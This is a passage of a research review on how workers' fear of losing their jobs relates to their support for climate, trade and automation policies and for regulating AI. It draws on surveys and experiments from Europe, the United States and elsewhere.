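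In a 2016 study, Endre Tvinnereim and Elisabeth Ivarsflaten used a large online panel to compare fossil fuel workers' views on different climate policies in Norway, where the oil and gas industry employs a sizable share of the workforce. According to the University of Bergen's *Climate policy*, a summary of the study, these workers were more likely than others to oppose measures that could harm their industry. But their support matched the national average for policies they did not see as a threat to their jobs, such as geothermal energy, which could offer related work. If these workers simply cared less about the climate, they would have been less supportive of both kinds of policy, so this is better evidence for the job motive than the seven-point gap.

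Compensation might win such workers over. *Fossil Fuel Communities Support Climate Policy Coupled with Just Transition Assistance* (Gazmararian, 2023) surveyed 248 people at county fairs in a coal and gas region of Appalachia and, in a parallel survey, 1,001 people across the United States. Both groups were more likely to choose packages that funded displaced workers' health care and pensions or paid an income during retraining. Relocation vouchers appealed to the national sample but not the Appalachian one, which would make sense if people value their surroundings as well as their income. In the Appalachian sample, 66% would support climate policy if it came with this kind of assistance.

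*What kind of energy transition?* is less encouraging. It reports that combining investment in renewables with compensation attracts left-leaning and centrist voters, but that low-income production workers who fear job loss tend to remain opposed. Both findings can be right, because Gazmararian surveyed residents of fossil fuel communities, including people whose own jobs were safe, while the production workers feared for their own. Gazmararian's experiment also offered a choice between forms of assistance, with no option to keep the mine open. The evidence that compensation can replace protection is therefore weak for people who expect to lose their own job.

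Insecurity may also make people resist policies that don't threaten their jobs. González-Rostani, Beiser-McGrath and Aklin (2026) used European surveys going back to 2002 and found that people facing long-term labour market risk were less supportive of carbon taxes, which have immediate and visible costs. Someone who expects to lose a job probably needs the money more, to build up savings, and so may object more than a secure worker to a cost that takes the same share of income. If this carries over to AI, insecure workers could be less willing than secure ones to pay for safety regulation that has no effect on their jobs.

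The OECD's *Taking the temperature on climate change and on just transition policies* finds no evidence of systematic pushback against ambitious climate policies in the 27 countries it covers. Workers in emission-intensive industries were less worried about climate change only in some cases. But people who worry about the climate may still oppose a particular rule. An oil worker, for example, could be very worried and still vote against a drilling ban.

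### Trade policy as protection for jobs

Trade barriers, by contrast, can protect insecure workers' jobs. A tariff on imported steel makes it easier for a domestic steelworks to stay open, so d is positive for its employees, and they share the cost with everyone who buys steel. Iversen and Soskice compare workers with specific skills to companies that cannot easily move their investments and so lobby the state for protection.

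Gallego and colleagues cite two studies that fit this expectation. Owen and Johnston (2017) found that support for trade protection was related to how routine people's tasks were. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2006) found that less educated people in much of the world were more opposed to free trade. Neither relationship proves that job insecurity is the cause. Education may change how people think about trade as well as how much they stand to lose from it. Gallego and colleagues describe the overall evidence on trade-related risk and protectionism as mixed.

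Even so, taken together with the climate studies, this evidence makes it unlikely that insecure workers simply like or dislike government intervention. Workers at risk from imports tend to want the state to intervene, while those at risk from climate policy tend to want it to hold back. The comparison is indirect because different researchers surveyed different people about each subject. Trade policy can also divide insecure workers, since a tariff that protects a steelworker's job may threaten the job of someone at a car plant that has to pay more for steel.

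### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that workers know their own risk, but many may not. In Gazmararian's Appalachian sample, 53% believed that coal was still competitive, although cheap natural gas had driven much of its decline. Someone who expects coal to recover will see climate policy as the main danger to a mining job. When Gazmararian told a random group of respondents that a move away from coal might be inevitable, their actual risk did not change, but they became more supportive of packages that included training for clean energy jobs.

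Researchers can misjudge workers' risk too. *Divisive jobs* (Pahontu, 2021) points out that most studies infer it from a person's occupation or industry, even though it varies considerably within occupations. Workers' prospects after losing a job also vary. *The green transition as the interest landscape of oil workers* (Houeland and Jordhus-Lier, 2026) notes that Norwegian oil workers may lose their jobs in the move to renewable energy but may also be especially well qualified for the new ones. A policy that threatens an engineer's job on an oil platform could also give them the chance to work in offshore wind.

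The model also leaves out concern for other people. Bechtel and colleagues told respondents that they might win a voucher worth 100 euros, pounds or dollars and asked whether they would give part of it to charity. Respondents who said they would were about ten percentage points more supportive of climate cooperation, a difference at least as large as the one between clean and polluting industries. Social norms and industry both predicted support when the researchers included them in the same analysis, so self-interest and concern for others can both help explain it.

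Concern for others could matter even more for AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) argue that people who expect to benefit from generative AI may still support more generous social policy because they expect it to harm others through no fault of their own. They also give a more selfish reason, which is that widespread unemployment and poverty affect people who keep their jobs too. They cite research in which fear of crime made rich people in very unequal regions more supportive of redistribution.

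Finally, workers may take their views from political parties or react to a loss of status. In *The Green Transition and Political Polarization Along Occupational Lines*, Heddesheimer, Hilbig and Voeten (2025) found that Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, gained more votes in counties with many polluting jobs once it had adopted a platform against green policies. The timing suggests that workers' interests did not move votes until a party campaigned on them. Caló, summarising the same research in *When the Green Transition Climate Policy Fuels Backlash*, emphasises that the backlash followed a perceived loss of status and that job loss was not the main mechanism. A coal worker who feels that the country now looks down on the job may vote against climate policy even if guaranteed equally paid work.

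## What did insecure workers want during earlier automation?

Before ChatGPT, studies of workers and technology mostly covered robots, computers and ordinary software. Workers who felt threatened by these technologies were more willing than others to let the government slow their adoption by employers. Researchers disagree about whether these workers also wanted more compensation, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how surveys measured fear and worded the policies. The older studies give a baseline for AI only on compensation, retraining and adoption limits, because none of them covered safety regulation.

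### Spanish workers in 2018

Gallego and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people in the Spanish workforce in November and December 2018. To measure concern, they told respondents that new technologies can destroy jobs and lower wages but can also create jobs and raise wages, then asked whether technological change at work would be good or bad for their own job opportunities over the next five years. Of the respondents, 53% expected good consequences, almost 19% expected bad ones and 24% expected neither. The question is broader than perceived job insecurity, because a payroll clerk who expected to keep the job at a lower wage could also have given a negative answer.

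The survey had one question about limiting adoption, which was whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of new technology in workplaces. It also had one question about spending on unemployment benefits and another about spending on public services and social benefits in general, both of which mentioned higher taxes.

Hardly anyone wanted technology to be adopted more slowly. In the control group, which answered without first thinking about technology, 66% wanted faster adoption, 29% wanted neither, and fewer than 5% wanted slower adoption. The control group was about a sixth of the sample, so 5% of it is only about 25 people. The group moderately favoured higher unemployment benefits, with average support of 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Its average support for broader social spending was 5.1.

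To separate workers' concern from their actual risk, Gallego and colleagues estimated a model that in simplified form is

support for slowing adoption = a + b × concern + c × task risk + controls,

where support, concern and task risk all run from 0 to 1. Task risk is higher for workers who rarely do tasks that are hard to automate, and the controls include education, income and broad occupation. The coefficient b was about 0.28, so support for slowing adoption was 28 points higher among the most concerned workers than among the least concerned.

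Those 28 points are hundredths of the answer scale, not a 28-percentage-point rise in the share of workers who wanted a slowdown. Respondents chose among five answers, from "accelerate a lot" at 0 to "slow down a lot" at 1, so each step is worth 25 points. The gap between the least and the most concerned workers is a little more than one step, such as from "somewhat accelerate" to "neither". Many of the concerned workers may have been unenthusiastic about new technology without wanting the government to hold it back.

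Workers who were more concerned did not demand more compensation. The estimates for both unemployment benefits and social spending were slightly negative, but too small to distinguish from zero.

Task risk mattered much less than concern. Its coefficient was 0.10 on its own, but fell to 0.05 and lost statistical significance once the model included concern. Routine task intensity had no reliable relationship with any of the three policies. One reason is that workers' fears were only weakly related to their risk. Concerned workers had an average task risk of 0.61 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.55 for the others.

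Only a third of the sample answered the concern questions, which also served as the prime, so the researchers had no direct measure of concern for the control group. Instead, they trained a machine-learning model on the people primed with technology to predict pessimism from characteristics such as age, education, income and ideology. They then used the model to estimate how pessimistic each person in the other groups would have been.

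The technology prime raised support for slowing adoption among people predicted to be pessimistic. It had no such effect on predicted optimists, and it did not noticeably change either group's support for benefits or social spending. This is better evidence of causation than the 28-point gap, but pessimism was not randomly assigned. Predicted pessimists also differed from optimists in schooling, income and political views, any of which could explain why the prime affected them differently.

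Gallego and colleagues suggest that threatened workers did not ask for compensation because they did not want to pay more tax. Many routine workers earned middling incomes and might have expected to pay more in tax than they would receive. Few politicians had presented compensation as an answer to automation, which may also explain why workers did not ask for it. The survey tested neither explanation.

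### Fear of job loss and dislike of new technology

In the later paper *Unpacking Technological Risks*, the Spanish researchers Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego distinguished fear of losing one's job to technology from "technostress", the strain of coping with new technology at work, and from general apprehension about technology's effects. Fear of job loss was modestly associated with support for some redistributive policies. Technostress and general apprehension were associated with support for limits on adopting technology, but not with support for redistribution.

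This complicates the 2018 result, because the concern closest to perceived job insecurity was the one associated with support for redistribution. Some of the demand for slower adoption may come from people who find new technology exhausting but don't particularly fear a layoff. For example, a payroll clerk learning a third software system in five years could want a slowdown and still feel secure in the job.

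Fear of job loss is probably only weakly linked to support for redistribution, though. In an earlier working paper, *Workers support for policies to address digitalization-related risks*, Bicchi, Gallego and Kuo (2023) found little evidence that any of the three kinds of concern affected support for compensation or retraining, but they did find a link between concern and support for adoption limits.

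The team's panel survey in Spain, run in 2018 and 2021, covered policies closer to the workplace. In *Stop tech?*, Gallego, Kuo and Bicchi asked about union involvement in companies' technology decisions, government regulation of workplace technology, taxes on technology firms and traditional compensation. Workers at higher risk of automation were more supportive of preventing or slowing it at the firm level, but no more supportive of compensation. In the 2018 survey, risk had hardly mattered once the researchers accounted for concern. The newer policies may have been easier to connect to one's own job. A clerk may have no opinion on how fast Spain should adopt technology, but a clear one on whether the employer should consult staff before buying payroll software.

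### Evidence of a demand for compensation

By contrast, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda (2019) did find that threatened workers wanted more from the welfare state. In the European Social Survey, workers in more routine occupations were more likely to want the government to reduce income inequality. Thewissen and Rueda used routine task intensity, the same measure that did not predict workers' answers in the Spanish study. However, the Spanish questions mentioned higher taxes, while the European question was only about whether the government should reduce differences in income. Routine workers may support reducing inequality but object to paying for it.

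The largest studies of fear itself used a 2020 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Preferred policy responses to technological change* (Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from employed people in 24 countries. It combined three possible threats to respondents' jobs within five years into an index of perceived risk: replacement by a robot, software or AI; replacement by someone on an internet platform; and job loss for lack of technological skill. This index is closer to perceived job insecurity than the Spanish question about job opportunities.

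Moving from the lowest to the highest perceived risk raised support for "compensatory and protective" policies by about half a standard deviation and lowered support for investment in education, retraining and digital infrastructure by about a tenth. Income mattered more than perceived risk, as support for compensation and protection fell by more than a standard deviation between the lowest and highest incomes in the survey.

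The compensatory and protective group combined unemployment benefits and a basic income with robot taxes and limits on working hours. Busemeyer and colleagues grouped these policies because people who supported one tended to support the others. But a worker who wanted only an adoption limit, such as a robot tax, would still have scored higher on the combined measure, so the researchers also analysed each policy separately. Fearful workers were more supportive of all four. Combining the policies therefore cannot fully explain why these results differ from the Spanish ones.

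The OECD survey's wording probably contributed. It presented every policy as a response to technological change and asked respondents to consider the possible costs and benefits for themselves and their families, but did not attach a tax rise to each benefit. The survey also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people had recently lost work and depended on the state. Busemeyer and colleagues think the pandemic made little difference because surveys from other years gave similar results.

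For a second question in the same survey, 24,676 respondents divided 100 points of an imaginary government fund among five policies (Busemeyer and Tober 2023, *Dealing with Technological Change*). On average they gave 22 points each to education for young people and to a basic income, 21 to retraining, 18 to public benefits such as unemployment insurance, and 17 to subsidies for firms in the hardest-hit industries.

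Out of 100 points, respondents with the highest perceived risk gave about three more to public benefits, two more to subsidies and one more to a basic income than those with the lowest, and gave less to education and retraining. Busemeyer and Tober argue that benefits replace income immediately, while retraining takes longer to help and may not lead to a job. This preference makes sense for someone with rent to pay, but the shift is small.

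Fearful workers leaned towards compensation over training, but the fund offered no way to slow or restrict technology, so the exercise cannot show whether they would have preferred an adoption limit to both. The subsidies were the closest option to such a limit, since the survey described them as a way to avoid job losses.

Answers also depended on how generous existing benefits were. In countries with generous unemployment insurance, people who felt their jobs were safe from technology gave benefits a lower priority than similar people elsewhere. Priorities differed less across countries among people who felt at high risk. A Danish clerk who feels safe may think the state already does enough, but change her mind if her own job is in danger.

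### What happens when workers learn about automation

These results are all correlations. Experiments that gave randomly chosen people new information had mixed results, and some changed what people believed about automation without changing what they wanted from government.

In a 2019 study, Baobao Zhang told Americans about their chances of losing their jobs to automation. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) reports that the information corrected their views of the threat to American jobs but did not change their preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade.

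In August and September 2022, Ladreit ran a related experiment with 2,977 Americans. All participants read a short news-style story about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workforce. Some were given no reason for the layoffs, while others read that machines would take over part of the production. Naming automation as the cause made no measurable difference to support for aid to displaced workers, for taxing or regulating firms, or for restricting trade and immigration.

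Naming automation as the cause also did not make readers see the layoffs as less fair. About 36% of those who read no explanation thought firms were justified in replacing people with robots if this brought better work at lower cost, and naming automation raised that share by about four percentage points. Readers also became more negative about technology's effect on American jobs (sociotropic concern), but not about its effect on their own (pocketbook concern).

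This experiment provides little evidence about how layoffs themselves affect people, because the comparison group also read about layoffs. Around three-quarters of that group already supported retraining and financial help for displaced workers, which left limited room for support to increase.

Telling workers about their own risk had a clearer effect. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers in March and April 2022. On average, the workers put their chance of losing their job to automation within ten years at about 35%. The researchers then showed half of them a figure for their own occupation and compared it with each worker's own estimate. The figure was the average guess of workers in that occupation from a 2020 survey. The researchers told some respondents that it came from economists at Oxford, and others that it reflected the opinion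 of people in similar jobs.

Workers who learned that their automation risk was higher than they had thought wanted more redistribution. When the figure they were given exceeded their own estimate by 50 to 100 percentage points, the average income tax rate they preferred rose by four percentage points, and the basic income they wanted more than doubled. They also became more supportive of publicly funded retraining, but no more likely to intend to retrain or change occupation themselves. These effects reflect an extreme surprise, as the figure was on average only 2.4 percentage points above the respondent's own estimate.

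The correlation between perceived risk of job loss and preferred tax rate was much larger than the experimental effect. In the group that received no information, people who saw no risk preferred an average tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs preferred about a third. Some of that gap presumably reflects other differences between people who fear losing their jobs and those who don't.

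Golin and Rauh's result is good evidence that automation fears sometimes create a demand for compensation. It is consistent with Ladreit's experiment if people change their minds only when the threat becomes personal. It is harder to reconcile with Zhang's result, because those respondents also learned about their own risk from automation. Golin and Rauh describe Zhang's evidence on policy preferences as inconclusive, so there may be an effect that the study could not detect.

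An experiment in China produced a different ranking of policies. In *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?*, Fan, Ning and Jing (2024) presented people with cases of robot installation. Respondents preferred training programs to robot taxes, robot quotas and unemployment benefits. They also favoured government help more when the robots were going into dangerous workplaces than into ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues attribute these preferences to a desire for beneficiaries who deserve help and policies that balance jobs against technological progress.

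This conflicts less with the OECD results than it seems to. Education and retraining were also popular in the OECD countries, but fearful workers favored them less. The Chinese ranking may likewise reflect the public's views more than those of insecure workers.

### Blaming trade and immigration

Workers who lose their jobs to technology may blame something else. Suppose a company buys software that does most of its payroll work and moves the few remaining tasks to an office abroad. The clerks may well notice the foreign office more than the software, even though the software eliminated most of the jobs. Ladreit cites work by Zhang and by Nicole Wu indicating that Americans often blame immigrants and globalisation for the effects of automation. Such workers might ask for tariffs or immigration limits, neither of which would stop employers from buying the software.

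Ladreit tested this idea among people who said they had lost a job to a robot. Among readers who were not told why the food manufacturer was laying people off, this group was 0.42 standard deviations more supportive of immigration restrictions than other respondents, and 0.27 more supportive of tariffs. Among readers told that automation was the cause, the gaps were only about 0.16 and 0.17 and were not statistically significant. Ladreit concludes that mistaken beliefs about the cause of layoffs explain part of the hostility to trade and immigration that follows automation.

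These numbers don't adequately support that conclusion. Given the margins of error, the drop from 0.42 to 0.16 could easily be due to chance. These respondents had just said that a robot took their job, so they were not mistaken about their own case. At most, they assumed that the company in the story had foreign competition or foreign workers in mind.

People may object more to foreign competition than to machines, even when they know which one is responsible. In *Automation versus openness* (2023), Kuo, Manzano and Gallego used vignettes (short fictional cases) and conjoint experiments to present respondents in Spain with different threats to jobs. Reading about offshoring or the hiring of foreign workers increased support for policies to prevent them, but reading about replacement by robots did not. Respondents also did not think that people who had lost jobs to automation deserved compensation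 more than people who had lost them to foreign competition. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) found something similar in the United States, where stories about trade led to strong demand for protection and stories about automation had relatively small effects.

Mentioning automation can still increase demand for limits on technology. In a 2022 study that Ladreit summarises, Wu prompted Americans to think about automation, and they became more supportive of restricting companies' use of new technology. Their average support for limits on trade and immigration did not change, although responses differed by party.

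Threatened workers may also express their discontent through their vote. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, which uses the OECD's 2022 survey, reports that graduates who felt vulnerable to technology were more supportive of right-wing populist parties and less supportive of left-wing ones. Researchers had mostly observed this pattern among workers with less education. A vote for such a party is weak evidence of which technology policy a person wants, because these parties campaign on many other issues.

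### What changed by 2024

The OECD repeated its survey in 2024, after ChatGPT had become widely known, with more than 27,000 people in 27 countries. It asked them how likely an AI tool such as ChatGPT was to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. Around 35% of those who gave an opinion thought this likely or very likely. The share was above 50% in Turkey and South Korea and about 20% in Estonia and Austria.

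Perceived risk hardly varied with education. In Golin and Rauh's American survey two years earlier, workers who had not finished high school put their risk from automation at 56% on average, compared with 32% among college graduates. The countries and questions differ, but the contrast fits the spread of automation from factories to offices. The gap was already modest in the OECD's 2020 survey, where 38% of workers without higher education and 32% of those with it expected a machine or software to replace them.

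Fear of AI was most clearly associated with support for robot taxes. After adjustment for education, income, age, sex and type of employment contract, about 60% of people who feared replacement supported such taxes, compared with 47% of those who did not. About 55% of the fearful supported a basic income, compared with about 50% of the rest. Close to half of each group supported more generous unemployment benefits, with support only slightly higher among the fearful. Retraining had less support among the fearful, at about 53%, than among the rest, at more than 60%.

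The 2020 survey had also found that fearful workers favoured robot taxes, a basic income and better benefits. The weak link between fear and support for unemployment benefits looks new. Attitudes could have changed, for instance if people expect AI to cause unemployment that outlasts ordinary unemployment insurance. The difference could also come from the questions, because the 2020 measure of fear included competition from online workers and a lack of technological skill. Neither survey followed the same people over time.

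The popularity of robot taxes does not mean that most fearful workers want technology to slow down. The tax would make automation more expensive, but as Busemeyer and colleagues point out, it could also pay for benefits. Supporters may want the revenue or think that technology companies should pay more tax. In Spain in 2018, almost nobody in the control group favoured a slowdown when asked about one explicitly.

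Robot taxes may also appeal to people who dislike welfare. In the 2024 data, respondents who thought many people receive benefits they don't deserve were less supportive of unemployment benefits and a basic income, but more supportive of robot taxes and retraining. Higher earners were less supportive of a basic income and better benefits, while support for robot taxes did not depend on income. In countries with high social spending, people who feared AI were less interested in expanding benefits or introducing a basic income than those elsewhere, but just as supportive of robot taxes.

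## Does fear of job loss raise support for regulating AI?

People who see AI as a risk are more supportive of regulating it, but there is little evidence that fear for one's own job adds much to that support. In the OECD's 2024 survey, people who feared replacement were more likely than others to favour robot taxes, but that is only a correlation. To test whether fear causes support, researchers would need to raise some workers' fear at random and then ask everyone in the study about a specific rule. So far they have done only parts of this, and most have asked about "regulation" or "limits" in general, which could mean anything from limits on adoption to safety regulation.

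### Reading that AI threatens jobs

In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) tried to separate self-interest from concern for others by varying whose jobs were at stake. Their survey experiment gave some people information about how technology will affect workers who do routine, repetitive tasks, gave others information about white-collar workers who do mental work, and gave a placebo group neither. Heinrich and Witko expected both kinds of information to raise support for regulating the technology, especially among people whose own type of job was described.

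Suppose the news about white-collar jobs raises a warehouse worker's support for regulation by two points and an accountant's by five. The warehouse worker has no job at stake in that story, so the two points reflect sociotropic concern. The accountant's extra three points reflect pocketbook concern, unless accountants simply react more to any news about technology. The news about routine work is a check on this, because it should move the warehouse worker more than the accountant.

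On average, people responded only modestly to the news, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly to the information about AI, and in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted.

Knowledge could matter because people have to recognise their own job in a story before it can frighten them, and many probably don't. In April 2026, the British public's median guess was that 35% of workers had jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Workers guessed 40%, but the International Monetary Fund's estimate is 70%. A payroll clerk who has never tried a language model might read about white-collar jobs and think of bankers. The clerk might also wonder which story applied, since payroll is office work but much of it is routine.

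Heinrich and Witko could not randomly assign how much people knew about technology. People who know a lot about it may also have more education or follow politics more closely, and either could explain why the job news affected them more. Their stronger response is good evidence that such news can raise support for regulation in some people, but weaker evidence that the rest of the public would respond the same way if they knew more.

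A more direct approach is to tell people about the risk to their own job. Golin and Rauh did this for automation in 2022 and found more demand for redistribution. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, an experiment on the programme of an April 2026 conference, has a similar design. It corrects people's beliefs about their job's automation risk, then measures their economic anxiety and support for public policies. The listing gives no results. Measuring anxiety is useful because a correction could change someone's policy views without making them more anxious. Even this design would not fully isolate self-interest, since a clerk who learns that payroll work is at high risk also learns that other payroll clerks face that risk.

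Heinrich, Archer and Witko have designed two experiments in Britain and the United States about companies that people know from their own region. They assume that most people judge AI by media reports of its economic effects, and note that even firms that prosper from AI may lay off staff. If they are right, a report of layoffs at a well-known local employer could affect support for regulation more than a reader's own exposure to automation.

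### Occupation and perceived risk

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how strongly respondents agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.3, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

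Occupation made almost no difference to the answers. After adjustment for country, age, education, income and several attitudes, professionals and managers scored less than a tenth of a point lower than people outside the labour force, as did manual workers. Skilled non-manual workers scored about the same as those outside the labour force. Given the margins of error, the gap could be about a quarter of a point at most.

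Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that concern about displacement is broadly shared rather than concentrated in particular occupations. This may be true, but their categories are too broad to show it. Respondents chose from 12 options, such as clerical support worker or machine operator, and the researchers merged these into four groups, one of which was for people outside the labour force. Software developers and dentists, for example, are both professionals, although a language model can do far more of a developer's work. Averaging across such a group hides any difference between exposed and unexposed workers. The study therefore provides good evidence that broad classes of workers agree about regulation, but only a weak test of whether occupational exposure affects support for it. A stronger test would give each detailed occupation an exposure score, such as the β score of Eloundou and colleagues.

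Adjusting for attitudes creates another problem, because one of those attitudes was how risky respondents thought AI was. If a translator's work makes her see AI as a risk, and this makes her want regulation, that effect appears in the model's estimate for perceived risk rather than its estimate for occupation. Leaving perceived risk out of the model would give a better estimate of the total effect of occupation.

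Perceived risk did predict support for regulation. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. But the question was about risk to "human society" and did not mention jobs, so it measures a broad concern for society that could be about anything from unemployment to war.

Across the whole sample, the correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11, so one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Support was lowest among people who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity, who scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw an opportunity. Simply having an opinion about AI may be part of what predicts support. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly were also more supportive, by 0.26 points.

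Fear for one's own job does not easily explain why support for regulation varies with age. People aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably retired, scored 0.60 points higher on support than people aged 18 to 34. In Gallup's American polling, younger workers were more worried than older ones that technology would affect their jobs. If that worry were the main source of support for regulation, young people should support it most. Job worries could still add to support among workers, since older people may want regulation for other reasons, such as a general distrust of new technology.

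Political ideology is another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. NatCen, a British research institute, cites a 2023 study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues which suggests that ideology shapes support for AI regulation more than self-interest does. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear effect. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. They averaged its effect over seven countries where left and right mean different things, so the average could hide an effect in one country.

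### What people choose when they compare proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their purpose, in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international.

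Respondents chose proposals meant to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" about 56% of the time and proposals meant to strengthen innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The gap was 22 points in Britain and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. About four in ten respondents failed an attention check, and the preference for safety was, if anything, slightly stronger among those who passed.

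Before the workplace proposals, respondents read that AI was replacing people in call centres, warehouses and fields such as accounting, translation and programming. They could easily have counted job loss among the "harms", so their preference for safety may not be support for safety regulation in the narrow sense. But the preference was just as strong for policing, at 12 points, and slightly stronger for warfare, at 14, and the introductions to those topics were about surveillance and attack drones. Fear of job loss is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people prefer safety to innovation.

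Respondents had no clear preference between government and technology firms' rules for the workplace, although they favoured governments by about five points in policing and three in warfare. Someone who wanted the state to stop employers from replacing staff would probably not be content with rules that technology firms wrote for themselves.

The preference for safety was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them negatively at work. That expectation is the survey's closest measure of personal economic concern, but it is broader than perceived job insecurity because it also covers harms such as closer monitoring or lower pay. The same pattern appeared for policing and warfare, where jobs were not the issue. One plausible explanation is that people who distrust AI both expect it to harm them and want more safety in every area of life.

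In an exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with respondents who had none of these. The preference for safety was 8.5 percentage points weaker in the advantaged group. This group's work is probably more exposed to language models, so if exposure alone made people want safety, its preference for safety should be stronger. But advantaged workers also have more savings to fall back on and may expect to gain more from innovation.

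People with more education or higher incomes nevertheless agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation. The same people can support regulation in general more than others do but be less supportive of making safety its purpose, so a finding about one attitude is poor evidence about the other.

### What using ChatGPT changed

Using AI can affect people differently from reading about it. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues had 1,041 working-age British adults complete three written tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to work without it. Both groups then answered questions about their jobs, AI and social policy.

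People who used ChatGPT were no more likely than the others to expect that AI, software or a robot would replace them within five years. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial for people like them and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to agree that the government should "limit the use of some forms of AI". Someone who agreed with that statement may have been thinking of facial recognition or weapons, so the answers are only a loose measure of support for limits on AI adoption.

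The treatment did not raise fear of replacement, so the experiment can't show how more fear would affect support for regulation. It does show that support for limits can fall even when people feel no safer in their jobs. Everyone in the sample had a ChatGPT account, and only a small share of either group thought they were likely to lose their job to technology, so there were few insecure workers to study.

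ChatGPT users wanted fewer limits on AI but more social policy. Support rose most clearly for government-provided training, while the increases for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs were only marginally significant. So in the abstract of the version published in 2025, Haslberger and colleagues mention only "activating" social policy, meaning measures such as training that help people adapt. They argue that using AI made people think of others who might lose out.

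The researchers inferred this concern for others rather than measuring it directly. Self-interest could also explain the result, because the question was about training for "everyone who wants to upgrade their skills", which includes the respondent. People who had just seen what ChatGPT can do might well want training in it themselves.

Differences between groups of participants also point towards self-interest. The researchers asked about another way to lose a job, namely being too weak with new technology or losing out to someone with better technological skills. The average answer barely changed, but the answers of particular groups did:

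| Group | Feared this without using ChatGPT | Feared this after using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 7% |
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| Graduates | 11% | 8% |
| Non-graduates | 6% | 14% |

Support for social policy tended to rise where fear of job loss rose, as the insurance argument predicts. Men's support for unemployment benefits and for training each rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Women's support for benefits fell by about the same amount, and their support for training did not change. Support also rose more among non-graduates, whose fear had more than doubled, than among graduates. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, so they are only suggestive, but they weaken the case that concern for others explains the overall result.

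Support for limits on AI fell among both graduates and non-graduates, even though non-graduates became more afraid of falling behind and wanted more from the welfare state. If this pattern is real, insecurity about AI can create demand for compensation and training without creating demand for regulation. Gallego and colleagues found the reverse in Spain, where concerned workers wanted slower adoption but not extra compensation. However, the Spanish study looked at people who were already worried about technology, while the British participants had just found it useful.

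The finding that using AI does not raise fear of job loss may be out of date. Hartley and colleagues found that Americans who used generative AI more at work thought they were more likely to lose their jobs to it. Most participants in the British experiment were novices, as only 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly and 23% never used it. They also spent only a few minutes editing a stranger's email, which is very different from watching AI do the core of one's own job for months. In 2023 ChatGPT could polish a payroll clerk's emails, but it could not operate the payroll system, as later AI agents can.

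The American correlation does not overturn the British experiment, because the fear may have come before the heavy use. But Haslberger and colleagues see their result as specific to its time, noting that workers may feel more at risk as AI improves and companies use it more widely (University of St.Gallen, *Does AI change what people expect from government?*, 2025). They plan to study whether people will then demand protection for themselves.

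The drop in support for limits could be more durable than the finding on fear. A programmer may expect AI to take her job within five years and still not want to work without it today. If heavy users both fear AI more and like it more, the two feelings could largely cancel out in their views on regulation. Repeating the experiment with current systems and tasks from people's own jobs would test this.

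### One's own job or everyone else's

Long before AI agents, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) found in *The End of Work Feels Near* that a majority of respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects in the labour market. Scientific information about the likely effects of automation reduced both worries.

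The gap between workers' worry about their own jobs and their worry about the economy persisted in a British survey of April 2026, in which 38% of workers worried that AI would replace their own job and 69% worried about its wider economic impact. Employers, who rarely have to fear losing their own jobs to automation, were nearly as worried about the economy, at 63%. In the same survey, 66% of the public said that AI companies should be closely regulated even if this slowed development, according to King's College London.

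These figures limit how much of that support can come from fear for one's own job. Workers made up 1,215 of the 2,000 respondents, or about 61%, according to King's College London. If 38% of them were worried about their own job, worried workers were about 23% of the whole sample. Even if all of them wanted close regulation, at least 43 of the 66 percentage points must have come from other people, such as pensioners, students and workers who felt secure. Worried workers therefore make up at most about a third of supporters. They may still be more supportive than other people, but this calculation cannot test that.

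Not all supporters of close regulation wanted job protection. Fifty-three percent of the public supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, with the revenue going to retraining, so at least 13% wanted AI companies closely regulated but did not support the tax. Two of the professors who presented the survey described the public mood differently. Elena Simperl said that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI", while Bobby Duffy saw a majority "favouring regulation and protection of jobs over fast adoption". Support for close regulation is compatible with both descriptions.

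To compare the two kinds of concern properly, researchers need to measure both in the same people. A simple model would be

support = a + b × worry about own job + c × worry about others' jobs + controls.

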